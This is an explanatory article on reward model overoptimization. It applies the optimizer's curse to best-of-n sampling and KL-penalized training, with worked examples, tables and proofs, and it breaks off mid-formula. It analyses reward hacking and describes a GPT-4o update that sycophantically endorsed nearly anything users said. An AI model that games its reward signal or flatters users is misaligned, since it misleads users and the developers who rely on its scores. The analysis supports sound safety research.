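# Does Concentrating Probability on Top-Scored Outputs Amplify Reward Model Errors?

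## What does it mean to amplify a reward model's errors?

A reward model is trained to score a language model's outputs as a proxy for human judgement or another true objective. Developers use the scores either to train the language model towards high-scoring outputs or to pick the best-scoring output from several samples. Some outputs score highly because they are good and others because the score is wrong, so a method that favours high scores favours both kinds. Decision analysts call a simpler version of this problem the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best noisy estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Whether stronger optimization "amplifies" the errors depends on what one measures, and researchers have measured at least three different things.

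Reward models usually learn from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews the standard method, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a score r using the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability of preferring answer a to answer b at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would fit the data equally well.

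### One prompt, four answers

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office. Another correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The table below adds two more answers and invented numbers.

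| Answer | Probability before optimization | Proxy score U | True value V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacob Zuma." | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa." | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three confident, well-formatted paragraphs about President Zuma | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The proxy score U is what the reward model assigns to an output. The true value V is what the output is actually worth, and the error X is the difference, so U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this notation. Once the reward model has been trained, X is fixed for each output, and the only randomness is in which output the language model produces.

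In this field, a policy is a language model viewed as assigning a probability to each possible output. The reference policy π_ref is the model before optimization, and the second column lists its probabilities. The optimized policy π is the model after optimization. Under π_ref, the average proxy score and the average true value are both 1.0, because the two errors cancel: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = 0. The reward model is therefore right on average about the reference policy's outputs, but it is badly wrong about one of the rarer ones, the essay on Zuma, which has the top score.

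Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes familiar errors of this kind, such as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. It also describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. The update had looked good on OpenAI's offline benchmarks, but a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main reward signals.

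### Two ways of favouring high scores

Best-of-n is the simpler method. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's weights stay as they were, but the outputs that reach the user now follow a new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write that distribution out for a finite set of answers with distinct scores. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-n returns y with probability

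F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting F⁻(y)^n removes the cases in which they all score lower than y. In the example, best-of-n returns the Zuma essay whenever at least one draw produces it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, with four draws and about 0.81 with sixteen.

Training with a KL penalty changes the model itself. The objective is to maximize

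E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π denotes an average over outputs drawn from π, the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt the best possible policy has a closed form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of the score over β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The essay's share rises from 0.10 to 0.24 with β = 2, and to 0.43 with β = 1. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the top-scored answer, and as β grows, the policy returns to π_ref. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and developers often adjust β during the run to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note.

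### Penalties for moving away

The KL penalty belongs to a large family of penalties that all depend on the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is how many times as likely an output is under π as under π_ref. At β = 2, the ratio is about 2.4 for the Zuma essay and about 0.5 for the bare "Jacob Zuma".

An f-divergence averages some function of that ratio over the outputs of the reference policy:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

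where f is convex and f(1) = 0. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Convexity guarantees that it never drops below zero. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, brought this family of penalties into direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse the general objective E_π[U] − β·D_f(π‖π_ref). Three choices of f matter most here.

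| Penalty | f(z) | Written out | What it penalizes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | z log z | E_π[log(π/π_ref)] | probability placed where π_ref has little |
| Forward KL | −log z | E_{π_ref}[log(π_ref/π)] | dropping outputs that π_ref produces |
| Chi-squared | ½(z − 1)² | ½·E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref − 1)²] | very large density ratios |

Much of the literature calls the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), "reverse KL" to distinguish it from the forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with Liu and colleagues' survey, compares the forward direction to a distillation or imitation objective, where the new model has to keep covering what the old one covered.

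The three divergences give very different values when π puts all its probability on the essay, which had probability 0.1 under π_ref. The KL divergence is log 10, about 2.3, and the chi-squared divergence is 4.5. The forward KL divergence is infinite, because π gives zero probability to three answers that π_ref could produce. If the essay had a probability of one in a million under π_ref, the KL divergence would be only 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence would be roughly 500,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases an alignment method on the chi-squared divergence's heavier penalty for large ratios.

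### Three senses of "amplify"

**Overstatement grows.** The overstatement of a policy is the average of U − V over its outputs, minus the same average under the reference policy:

E_π[U − V] − E_{π_ref}[U − V].

Overstatement is the gain in proxy score minus the gain in true value. We subtract the reference average because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Otherwise, adding a constant to every score could create or remove overstatement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, likewise recentre every reward model so that the initial policy averages zero. They describe the remaining gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and treat it as a sign of how far optimization has exploited the reward model.

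**True value falls.** In this sense, amplification means that the outputs get worse, and researchers use two thresholds for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so the policy has passed a peak. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores better on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a stricter threshold for what they call reward hacking, requiring the optimized policy to have lower true reward than the policy it started from. They argue that a designer whose optimized policy falls below that threshold might as well have kept the original.

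**The policy falls short of an alternative.** This sense compares the policy with another one allowed the same movement away from π_ref. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, study the largest true gain any policy can make within a fixed KL budget. A related quantity is regret, the true value of some comparator policy minus that of the policy being evaluated. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) judge best-of-n by its regret. A policy can improve on its starting point and still have positive regret, because errors in the scores steered it away from a better policy.

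Best-of-n on the four answers separates the first two senses.

| Draws n | Average proxy score | Average true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 2.44 |

As the number of draws rises from one to three, the reward model's overstatement grows, but the answers also improve. At five draws, the true value is below its peak but still above the reference policy's, so this is overoptimization but not yet reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. At sixteen draws, the true value is below the reference policy's, so this is both overoptimization and reward hacking.

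For the comparison with an alternative, take a KL budget of 0.16. Best-of-2 fits within it and averages a true value of 1.30. The KL-penalized policy with β = 2 also fits and averages 1.10. It beats the reference policy and falls short of best-of-2. (With four invented answers, the ordering carries no lesson about the two methods in general.)

Overstatement can also grow without either of the other two problems appearing, however far optimization goes. Suppose a reward model's scores are exactly twice the true value, U = 2V. The error is then X = V, so overstatement equals the gain in true value and grows with it. But the ranking is perfect, so favouring high scores never lowers the true value. No policy at the same KL distance does better than the KL-penalized optimum, since maximizing U also maximizes V. It is fair to say that this reward model merely has the wrong units, and Gao and colleagues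 rescale their proxy scores after the experiments because the training labels had left the scores miscalibrated. Still, anyone who took the doubled scores at face value would expect twice the actual improvement.

Conversely, a policy that never leaves π_ref has no overstatement, but it can still fall far short of what its budget allowed. The question "Does concentrating probability amplify the errors?" therefore has three senses, and each answer below specifies which one it addresses.

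### Why equal β is not an equal comparison

Suppose someone trains one policy with a KL penalty and another with a chi-squared penalty, sets β = 1 for both, and finds less overstatement in the second. The finding is close to meaningless, since the second policy may show less overstatement only because it moved less. β converts units of divergence into units of score, and the two divergences have different units. The policy that puts all its probability on the Zuma essay incurs a penalty of 2.3β under KL and 4.5β under chi-squared. The scale of the chi-squared penalty also varies between papers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define it with the factor ½, whereas Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues leave the factor out, so β = 1 without the factor is equivalent to β = 2 with it.

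A comparison has to hold something else equal, usually KL distance. According to Beirami and colleagues, researchers customarily plot expected reward against KL(π‖π_ref) and compare the curves. Gao and colleagues are wary of this when the optimization methods differ, because some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the true value, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence. The comparison also favours the KL-penalized optimum, which by construction has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL distance. A policy trained with a different penalty can at best match that score at the same distance.

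Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score itself as another yardstick, since it is what is optimized directly. If two policies have made the same gain in proxy score, the one with less overstatement must have more true value. One can also match policies on true value and compare how much their proxy scores rose to reach it. This requires a measure of V, which experimenters can arrange but developers usually lack, and it works only up to the highest true value that both policies reach.

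Laidlaw and colleagues try a range of coefficients for each divergence and report the results for the best one. The range is wider for KL because theory gives less guidance there. This comparison shows how well a well-tuned penalty can work, but finding the best coefficient requires access to the true reward, and the best policies for each divergence may have different KL distances and proxy scores.

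Comparing policies at equal KL distance can give a different verdict from comparing them at equal proxy score. With the reward model that has doubled scores, a chi-squared policy that differs from the KL-penalized one shows less overstatement at equal KL distance, but only because it has gained less proxy reward and less true reward. At equal proxy score, the two policies show the same overstatement.

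## Why does the option with the highest estimate tend to disappoint?

Best-of-n picks the highest of several imperfect scores, much as an auction can pick the highest of several bids based on imperfect estimates. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry was earning so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms bought those rights in sealed-bid auctions, and each relied on its own geologists' estimate of the oil under a tract. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, describe the engineers' insight, known as the winner's curse. A firm won where its geologists had been unusually optimistic, so the auctions it won were not a random sample of its bids.

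*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the harsher version, the winning bid for an oil tract exceeds the tract's value, and the firm loses money. In the milder version, the tract is worth less than the firm's experts estimated, so the firm is disappointed but may still make a profit. The evidence from oil leases is stronger for the milder version. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, but another analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that firms would have made profits. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders in the second analysis would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

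Auction winners can overpay even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. Thaler reports an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

The trouble that arises in an auction, where many people estimate the value of one thing, also arises when one person estimates the value of many things and picks among them. In 1974 Brown pointed out that when a company chooses among investment projects, the few it selects will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. In 1984 Harrison and March described "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision-maker expected and what happened, and showed that it leans towards disappointment when uncertainty is great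 or the alternatives are many. Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it enough.

Gelman, Rogard and Lu worked on the same problem independently of Smith and Winkler. Their 2007 paper, which Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse*, covers decision trees in which an analyst makes a separate choice at each of many forks. If the analyst picks the better-looking branch every time and then averages the winning estimates, the average overstates the value of the whole tree. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two.

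### Unbiased estimates, biased winner

A decision-maker must choose among n options with true values V₁, …, Vₙ. Smith and Winkler define a true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. A real study has limited resources, so it produces only estimates, U₁, …, Uₙ. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate, and the expected disappointment is the average of U − V for that option.

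The main assumption is that the estimates are unbiased:

E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every option i.

If the analyst repeated the study many times, each option's estimates would average out to its true value, so a random pick would cause no disappointment on average. Expected disappointment is therefore a case of the overstatement defined earlier, with the random pick as the reference policy.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a very short proof that choosing the top estimate spoils this. Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option with the highest true value. Then

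U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b. The right one holds because no estimate is higher than c's. Over repetitions of the study, the last term averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased, so the first term must average zero or more. It can average exactly zero only if the best option always has, or ties for, the highest estimate. Otherwise, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

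The proof requires only that the best option's estimate be unbiased. The errors can follow any distribution and can be correlated, and some options can have much noisier estimates than others. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to reach the same conclusion for an analyst who minimizes an estimated cost. For a maximum, the argument is that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest average estimate, which is V_b, and no choice can deliver more than V_b.

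The winning option's estimate can be too high on average even when every option's estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all repetitions, including those in which another option wins, but an option is more likely to win in the repetitions where its error is positive.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

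The noisier the estimates, the more the top one tends to exceed the true value. If three projects are each worth $10 million, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2 million, the top estimate will average about $11.7 million.

More options mean more chances of an extreme error. A textbook by Russell and Norvig, which lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives a disappointment of around two standard deviations for 30 options. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates 2.25 for 50. The table below gives values for other numbers of options, n, and compares them with √(2 log n), a common approximation for large n.

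| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The approximation comes from an upper bound. Write M for the largest of n standard normal draws. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ n·exp(t²/2),

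where the last step replaces the largest of n positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + t/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n). The bound is loose for small n, but the ratio between it and the true figure approaches one as n grows.

The disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles it, and so does doubling the noise. This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, since errors with heavier tails produce larger extremes.

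### When some options really are better

Smith and Winkler point out that equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because the options would tie even if the estimates were perfect. They therefore also consider three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit noise. As Δ grows, the best option gets the highest estimate more often, and the disappointment shrinks.

The 2006 paper gave wrong numbers for this example, and later works have copied them. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes them to a simulation error. At a separation of 1.0, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The paper's figure for how often the best option wins, 73%, was correct.

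A simple identity helps to interpret these numbers:

U_c − V_c = (U_c − V_b) + (V_b − V_c).

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds what a perfect choice would have delivered. The second is regret relative to the best option. The table splits Smith and Winkler's corrected figures into these two parts, which follow from the same normal model.

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Excess over the best option's value | Regret | Best option chosen |
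|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 92% |

The 2006 figures in the "excess" column are wrong. The original simulation apparently compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the value of the option chosen. This left out the regret (the difference between those two values), which is more than half of the total at a separation of 1.0.

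Unlike disappointment, regret is zero when the options are equally good, because no choice is worse than another. It is also small when the options are far apart in value, because the best one nearly always gets the highest estimate. Regret peaks in between, where wrong choices are common and moderately worse than the best option.

Arbuzov gives a formula for the case where the true values are drawn from a normal distribution. Let λ be the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences in value. The expected disappointment is then √(1 − λ) times what it would be for equally good options with the same noise. With ten options, unit noise and λ = 0.8, the expected disappointment is 0.69 instead of 1.54, and the chosen option is expected to be worth 2.75 more than the average option. Adding options raises the disappointment and the gain over the average option in the same proportion,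 so in this model a larger search produces a better pick and a more exaggerated estimate of its value.

### An inflated forecast or a wrong pick

The optimizer's curse can therefore lead a decision-maker to expect too much from a good choice, or to make a bad one. In his note, Gelman insists that the curse refers only to the over-optimistic estimate, and that the decision-maker does not choose badly.

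Choosing the option with the highest estimate is right when all the estimates are equally noisy, the noise is normal, and nothing else distinguishes the options in advance. At a separation of 1.0, the decision-maker still picks wrongly 27% of the time, but no other way of using the three estimates would do better on average. Subtracting the expected disappointment from every estimate would correct the forecast without changing the ranking.

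How much an inflated forecast matters depends on its use. A company that sets its budget by the forecast will run short, but someone who only needs to pick an option can ignore the inflation. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats the accuracy of the winner's estimated value and the regret from the choice as separate objectives. It finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

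An inflated estimate can lead to a wrong choice when there is also an alternative whose value is known. Suppose the three options worth zero compete with a status quo known to be worth 0.5. The highest of the three estimates exceeds 0.5 about 67% of the time, and a decision-maker who takes estimates at face value will then give up something worth 0.5 for something worth nothing. The status quo is passed over because its estimate has no noise, so it can't be overestimated as the others can.

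### Noisier options win too often

When some estimates are noisier than others, the highest one tends to come from a noisier source. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, with the standard deviation of their errors ranging from 0.2 to 1.1. If all were equally noisy, each would win 10% of the time. Instead, the noisiest bidder wins 20.5% of contests and the most precise wins 0.85%. A bidder with a perfect estimate, facing nine others with symmetric errors, would win only when all nine guessed too low, which happens once in 512 contests.

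With equally good options, the noisy winner costs nothing except a bad forecast. The damage comes when the reliable option is also the better one. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has a good example, with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has the label 50 and almost no noise, so we can treat it as holding exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The commenter generated nine such labels and got

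53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45, 54.

The highest label is 60, and whoever takes that box gets 45 coins. Five of the nine inferior boxes have labels above 50.

This result is typical. A single noisy label exceeds 50 about 26% of the time, so at least one of the nine does so about 94% of the time. Even if ties go to the reliable box, choosing the highest label finds that box in only about 6% of draws. Choosing at random would find it 10% of the time, so choosing by label is worse than chance even though every label is unbiased.

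Noise can make a worse box the most likely winner only if some labels are noisier than others. If all ten labels had the same amount of dice error, the box with 50 coins would often lose, but it would still be more likely to win than any other single box. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) describes the curse as both an overestimation of the top causes and a bias in the ranking towards uncertain ones.

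Subtracting the same amount from every estimate does not help here, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Noisier estimates need a larger discount, which Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction provides.

### Errors that all the options share

So far the errors have been independent. In practice, one mistaken assumption often affects many estimates. Smith and Winkler mention an oil company comparing several ways to develop the same field. Its estimates may all depend on one figure for the amount of oil in place, and if that figure is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

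An error of this kind does much less harm to the choice than an independent one. Write each estimate as

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + S + Xᵢ,

where S is the same for every option and Xᵢ is the option's own error. Adding S to every estimate leaves the highest one highest, so S cancels in the choice. It also contributes nothing to the expected disappointment if it averages zero, because the decision-maker never selects for it.

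Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker then picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winning estimate is right on average. For equally good options with normal errors of equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, the average disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it and a negative correlation increases it.

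The error cancels out only among options that share it. If the oil company's estimate for the field is too high, the company may still rank the development plans correctly but be wrong to develop the field at all.

An error that shifts every option's score equally doesn't change which option wins, but an error about a single option can. Averaging several judges' scores reduces their individual noise, but not the errors they share about a particular option. Arbuzov considers a leaderboard of 20 equally good AI models, on which judges have both random noise and lasting biases for or against particular models. With one judge, the winner's score is too high by 2.09 on average. Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their biases are independent, but only to 1.07 if the biases have a correlation of 0.9.

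A reward model can make errors of both kinds. The arbitrary zero point of its scale shifts every score equally, so it cancels. A bonus for length cancels when the reward model compares two equally long answers, but favors the longer one when their lengths differ.

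## Does the curse carry over from picking one option to shifting probability?

The optimizer's curse affects a decision-maker who picks the single option with the highest estimate. It also applies to training with a KL penalty, which moves probability towards many high-scoring outputs at once. The size of the curse then depends on the average true value of the outputs at each score. If true values and errors are normal and independent, every method that reweights outputs by score alone turns the same share of its proxy gain into true gain.

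Fix a prompt, and suppose that the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) depends on an output only through its score, so that it equals w(U(y)) for some function w. Outputs with the same score then keep their relative probabilities. Best-of-n has this property, and so does the KL-penalized optimum, for which w(u) is proportional to exp(u/β). Let m(u) = E[V | U = u] be the average true value, under the reference policy, of the outputs that receive score u. This is the regression curve of true value on score. Then

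E_π[V] = E_{π_ref}[w(U)·V] = E_{π_ref}[w(U)·m(U)] = E_π[m(U)].

The second step averages V among the outputs that share a score, which works because they all have the same weight. The policy's true value is therefore the average height of the regression curve over the scores that the policy produces. In the earlier example with four answers, the curve has heights 0, 2, 2 and 0 at scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Best-of-n first moved probability to the middle scores and then to the Zuma essay at the top score, so the true value rose and then fell.

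A real training run can also shift probability between outputs with equal scores, so the identity describes the ideal optimum and only approximates what developers get. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike in plots of true reward against proxy score than in plots against KL distance. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in true reward, and it later peaked at a higher true reward.

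### A constant exchange rate

Suppose that V and X are independent and normal under the reference policy, each with mean zero, and let

h = Var V / (Var V + Var X).

The ratio h is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in value, which Arbuzov writes as λ. The regression curve is then the straight line m(u) = hu. The covariance of V − hU with U is Var V − h(Var V + Var X), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − hU averages zero at every score.

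Putting the line into the identity gives

E_π[V] = h·E_π[U], and overstatement = (1 − h)·E_π[U].

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They describe optimization as increasing both true reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) makes the same assumption and multiplies a policy's expected proxy reward by a constant to get its expected true reward.

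Concentrating probability on higher scores therefore increases the absolute overstatement but leaves its share of the proxy gain unchanged, and it never lowers the true value. The choice of divergence affects how much proxy gain a policy makes for a given amount of movement, but each unit of proxy gain still adds h units of true value.

### Best-of-16, worked through

Let Var V = Var X = 1, so h = ½ and the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so best-of-16 has an average proxy score of 1.766 × √2 ≈ 2.50 and an average true value of half that, 1.25.

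Its KL distance follows from the density ratio. For continuous scores the ratio is n·F(u)^(n−1), where F(u) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than u. The average of log F over the winning scores is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

If scores are normally distributed with variance 2, the KL-penalized optimum raises the average score by 2/β, leaves the variance at 2, and has a KL distance of 1/β². The table compares the two methods.

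| Policy | KL distance | Proxy score | True value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| KL penalty, same KL distance (β = 0.74) | 1.84 | 2.71 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| KL penalty, same proxy score (β = 0.80) | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

At equal KL distance, the KL-penalized policy has the larger overstatement but also the higher true value. At equal proxy score, the two policies have the same true value, and the KL-penalized one has the smaller KL distance.

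The errors do cause a loss in the third sense of amplification, the shortfall against an alternative. With a KL budget of 1.84 nats, a policy that could optimize V directly would reach a true value of 1.92, compared with 1.35 for the best policy that can use only the scores. In this model the second value is always √h times the first, so the absolute gap widens as the KL budget grows.

### When the curve bends or falls

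The straight line is specific to the normal model. Aouad and colleagues plotted the true rewards of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts against a normal distribution and found that the rewards departed from it systematically, particularly in the tails.

Much of the result survives if only the errors are normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that with independent normal error, the slope of the regression curve at u is Var(V | U = u)/Var X. A variance cannot be negative, so the curve never falls, whatever the distribution of true values, but it can flatten. Suppose answers are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), half are right, and the error has a standard deviation of one. Then m(u) = 1/(1 + exp(½ − u)). Raising the score from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the chance of a right answer by 38 percentage points, but raising it another two points adds only 10. Almost all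 further proxy gain is then overstatement, although the answers still improve slightly.

If the curve never falls, drawing more samples in best-of-n doesn't lower the average true value. Each extra draw either leaves the selected output unchanged or replaces it with a higher-scoring one, and a higher score means at least as much true value on average.

Suppose wrong answers score 0 and right answers score 1, except that a glitch adds three points to one answer in ten at random. Answers scoring 0 or 3 are then wrong and answers scoring 1 or 4 are right, so the curve has heights 0, 1, 0 and 1 at scores 0, 1, 3 and 4. If half the answers are right, best-of-4 returns a right answer 80% of the time. Best-of-13 does so only 74% of the time, because its 13 draws often include a wrong answer with the bonus but no right answer with it. Best-of-50 returns a right answer 93% of the time.

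This example contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that under best-of-n and similar methods the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem holds when the regression curve turns at most once, but in this example the true value turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the true value under best-of-n has no more turning points than the regression curve.

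They also measured the curve for 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on a Python programming benchmark. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and then dropped by 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, accuracy began falling at best-of-2 and dropped by as much as 17 points.

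These measurements are weak evidence about larger searches. Best-of-n picks mostly from the top 1/n of scores, and with 64 draws nearly half the winners come from the top 1%. A reward model error confined to the top 0.1% would hardly show in a test with 32 answers but would matter a great deal with a thousand draws.

### The same average score with a different spread

When the curve is not a straight line, two policies with the same average proxy score can have different true values. Jensen's inequality gives the direction. Suppose policy B's scores are distributed like policy A's plus some extra noise ε, which averages zero at every score a of policy A. If m is concave, then

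E[m(a + ε)] ≤ m(a),

so policy B has the lower true value. If m is convex, the inequality reverses and the wider spread helps.

In the worked example, the KL-penalized policy and best-of-16 both have an average score of 2.50, but the policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.77 for best-of-16. The policy's score distribution has the same average with more probability at both extremes and less in the middle, so it is a noisier version of the best-of-16 distribution in Jensen's sense.

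Two curves show the size of the effect. The first, m(u) = 0.5u − 0.1u², flattens and then falls beyond a score of 2.5. The second, m(u) = 0.5u + 0.1u², steepens as the score rises.

| Policy, average proxy score 2.50 | True value, concave curve | True value, convex curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.57 | 1.93 |
| KL penalty | 0.42 | 2.07 |

On the concave curve, using the full 1.84 nats that best-of-16 uses raises the KL-penalized policy's average score to 2.71, but its true value stays at 0.42.

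So the choice of divergence affects the exchange rate once the curve bends, but no divergence is best for every curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion when comparing training, selection and prompt revision. We cannot rank methods by vulnerability using their distance from the starting policy, because a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby mistake and a large one can lead to outputs that the evaluator scores correctly.

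### Noise that differs between outputs

The regression curve can fall even if every error is normally distributed with mean zero. In the previous section's example of ten boxes of coins, the ones with noisier labels were picked too often. Similarly, bad answers get top scores too often when a reward model's scores are noisier for them than for good answers.

Suppose half the answers are good, with V = 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with V = 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score 1.3, about 70% are good. That share falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 14% at a score of 4, because a very high score is more likely to come from a large error on a bad answer than from a moderate error on a good one.

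| Draws n | 1 | 3 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that best-of-n returns a good answer | 50% | 59% | 40% | 16% |

The KL-penalized optimum does no better. Its share of good answers peaks at 54% with β = 3, returns to 50% with β = 1.5, and falls to 38% with β = 1.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose variance depends on the true value. As n grows, the true value of the answer best-of-n picks approaches whichever true value has the noisiest scores, so if bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up picking bad answers. Standard tests can miss the problem. In one of the simulations where the true value began to fall, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%.

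### Errors that move with true value

A reward model may also overrate or underrate good answers systematically. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but let V and X be correlated. Under strong optimization, the ratio of true value to proxy score becomes

(Var V + Cov(V, X)) / (Var V + Var X + 2·Cov(V, X)),

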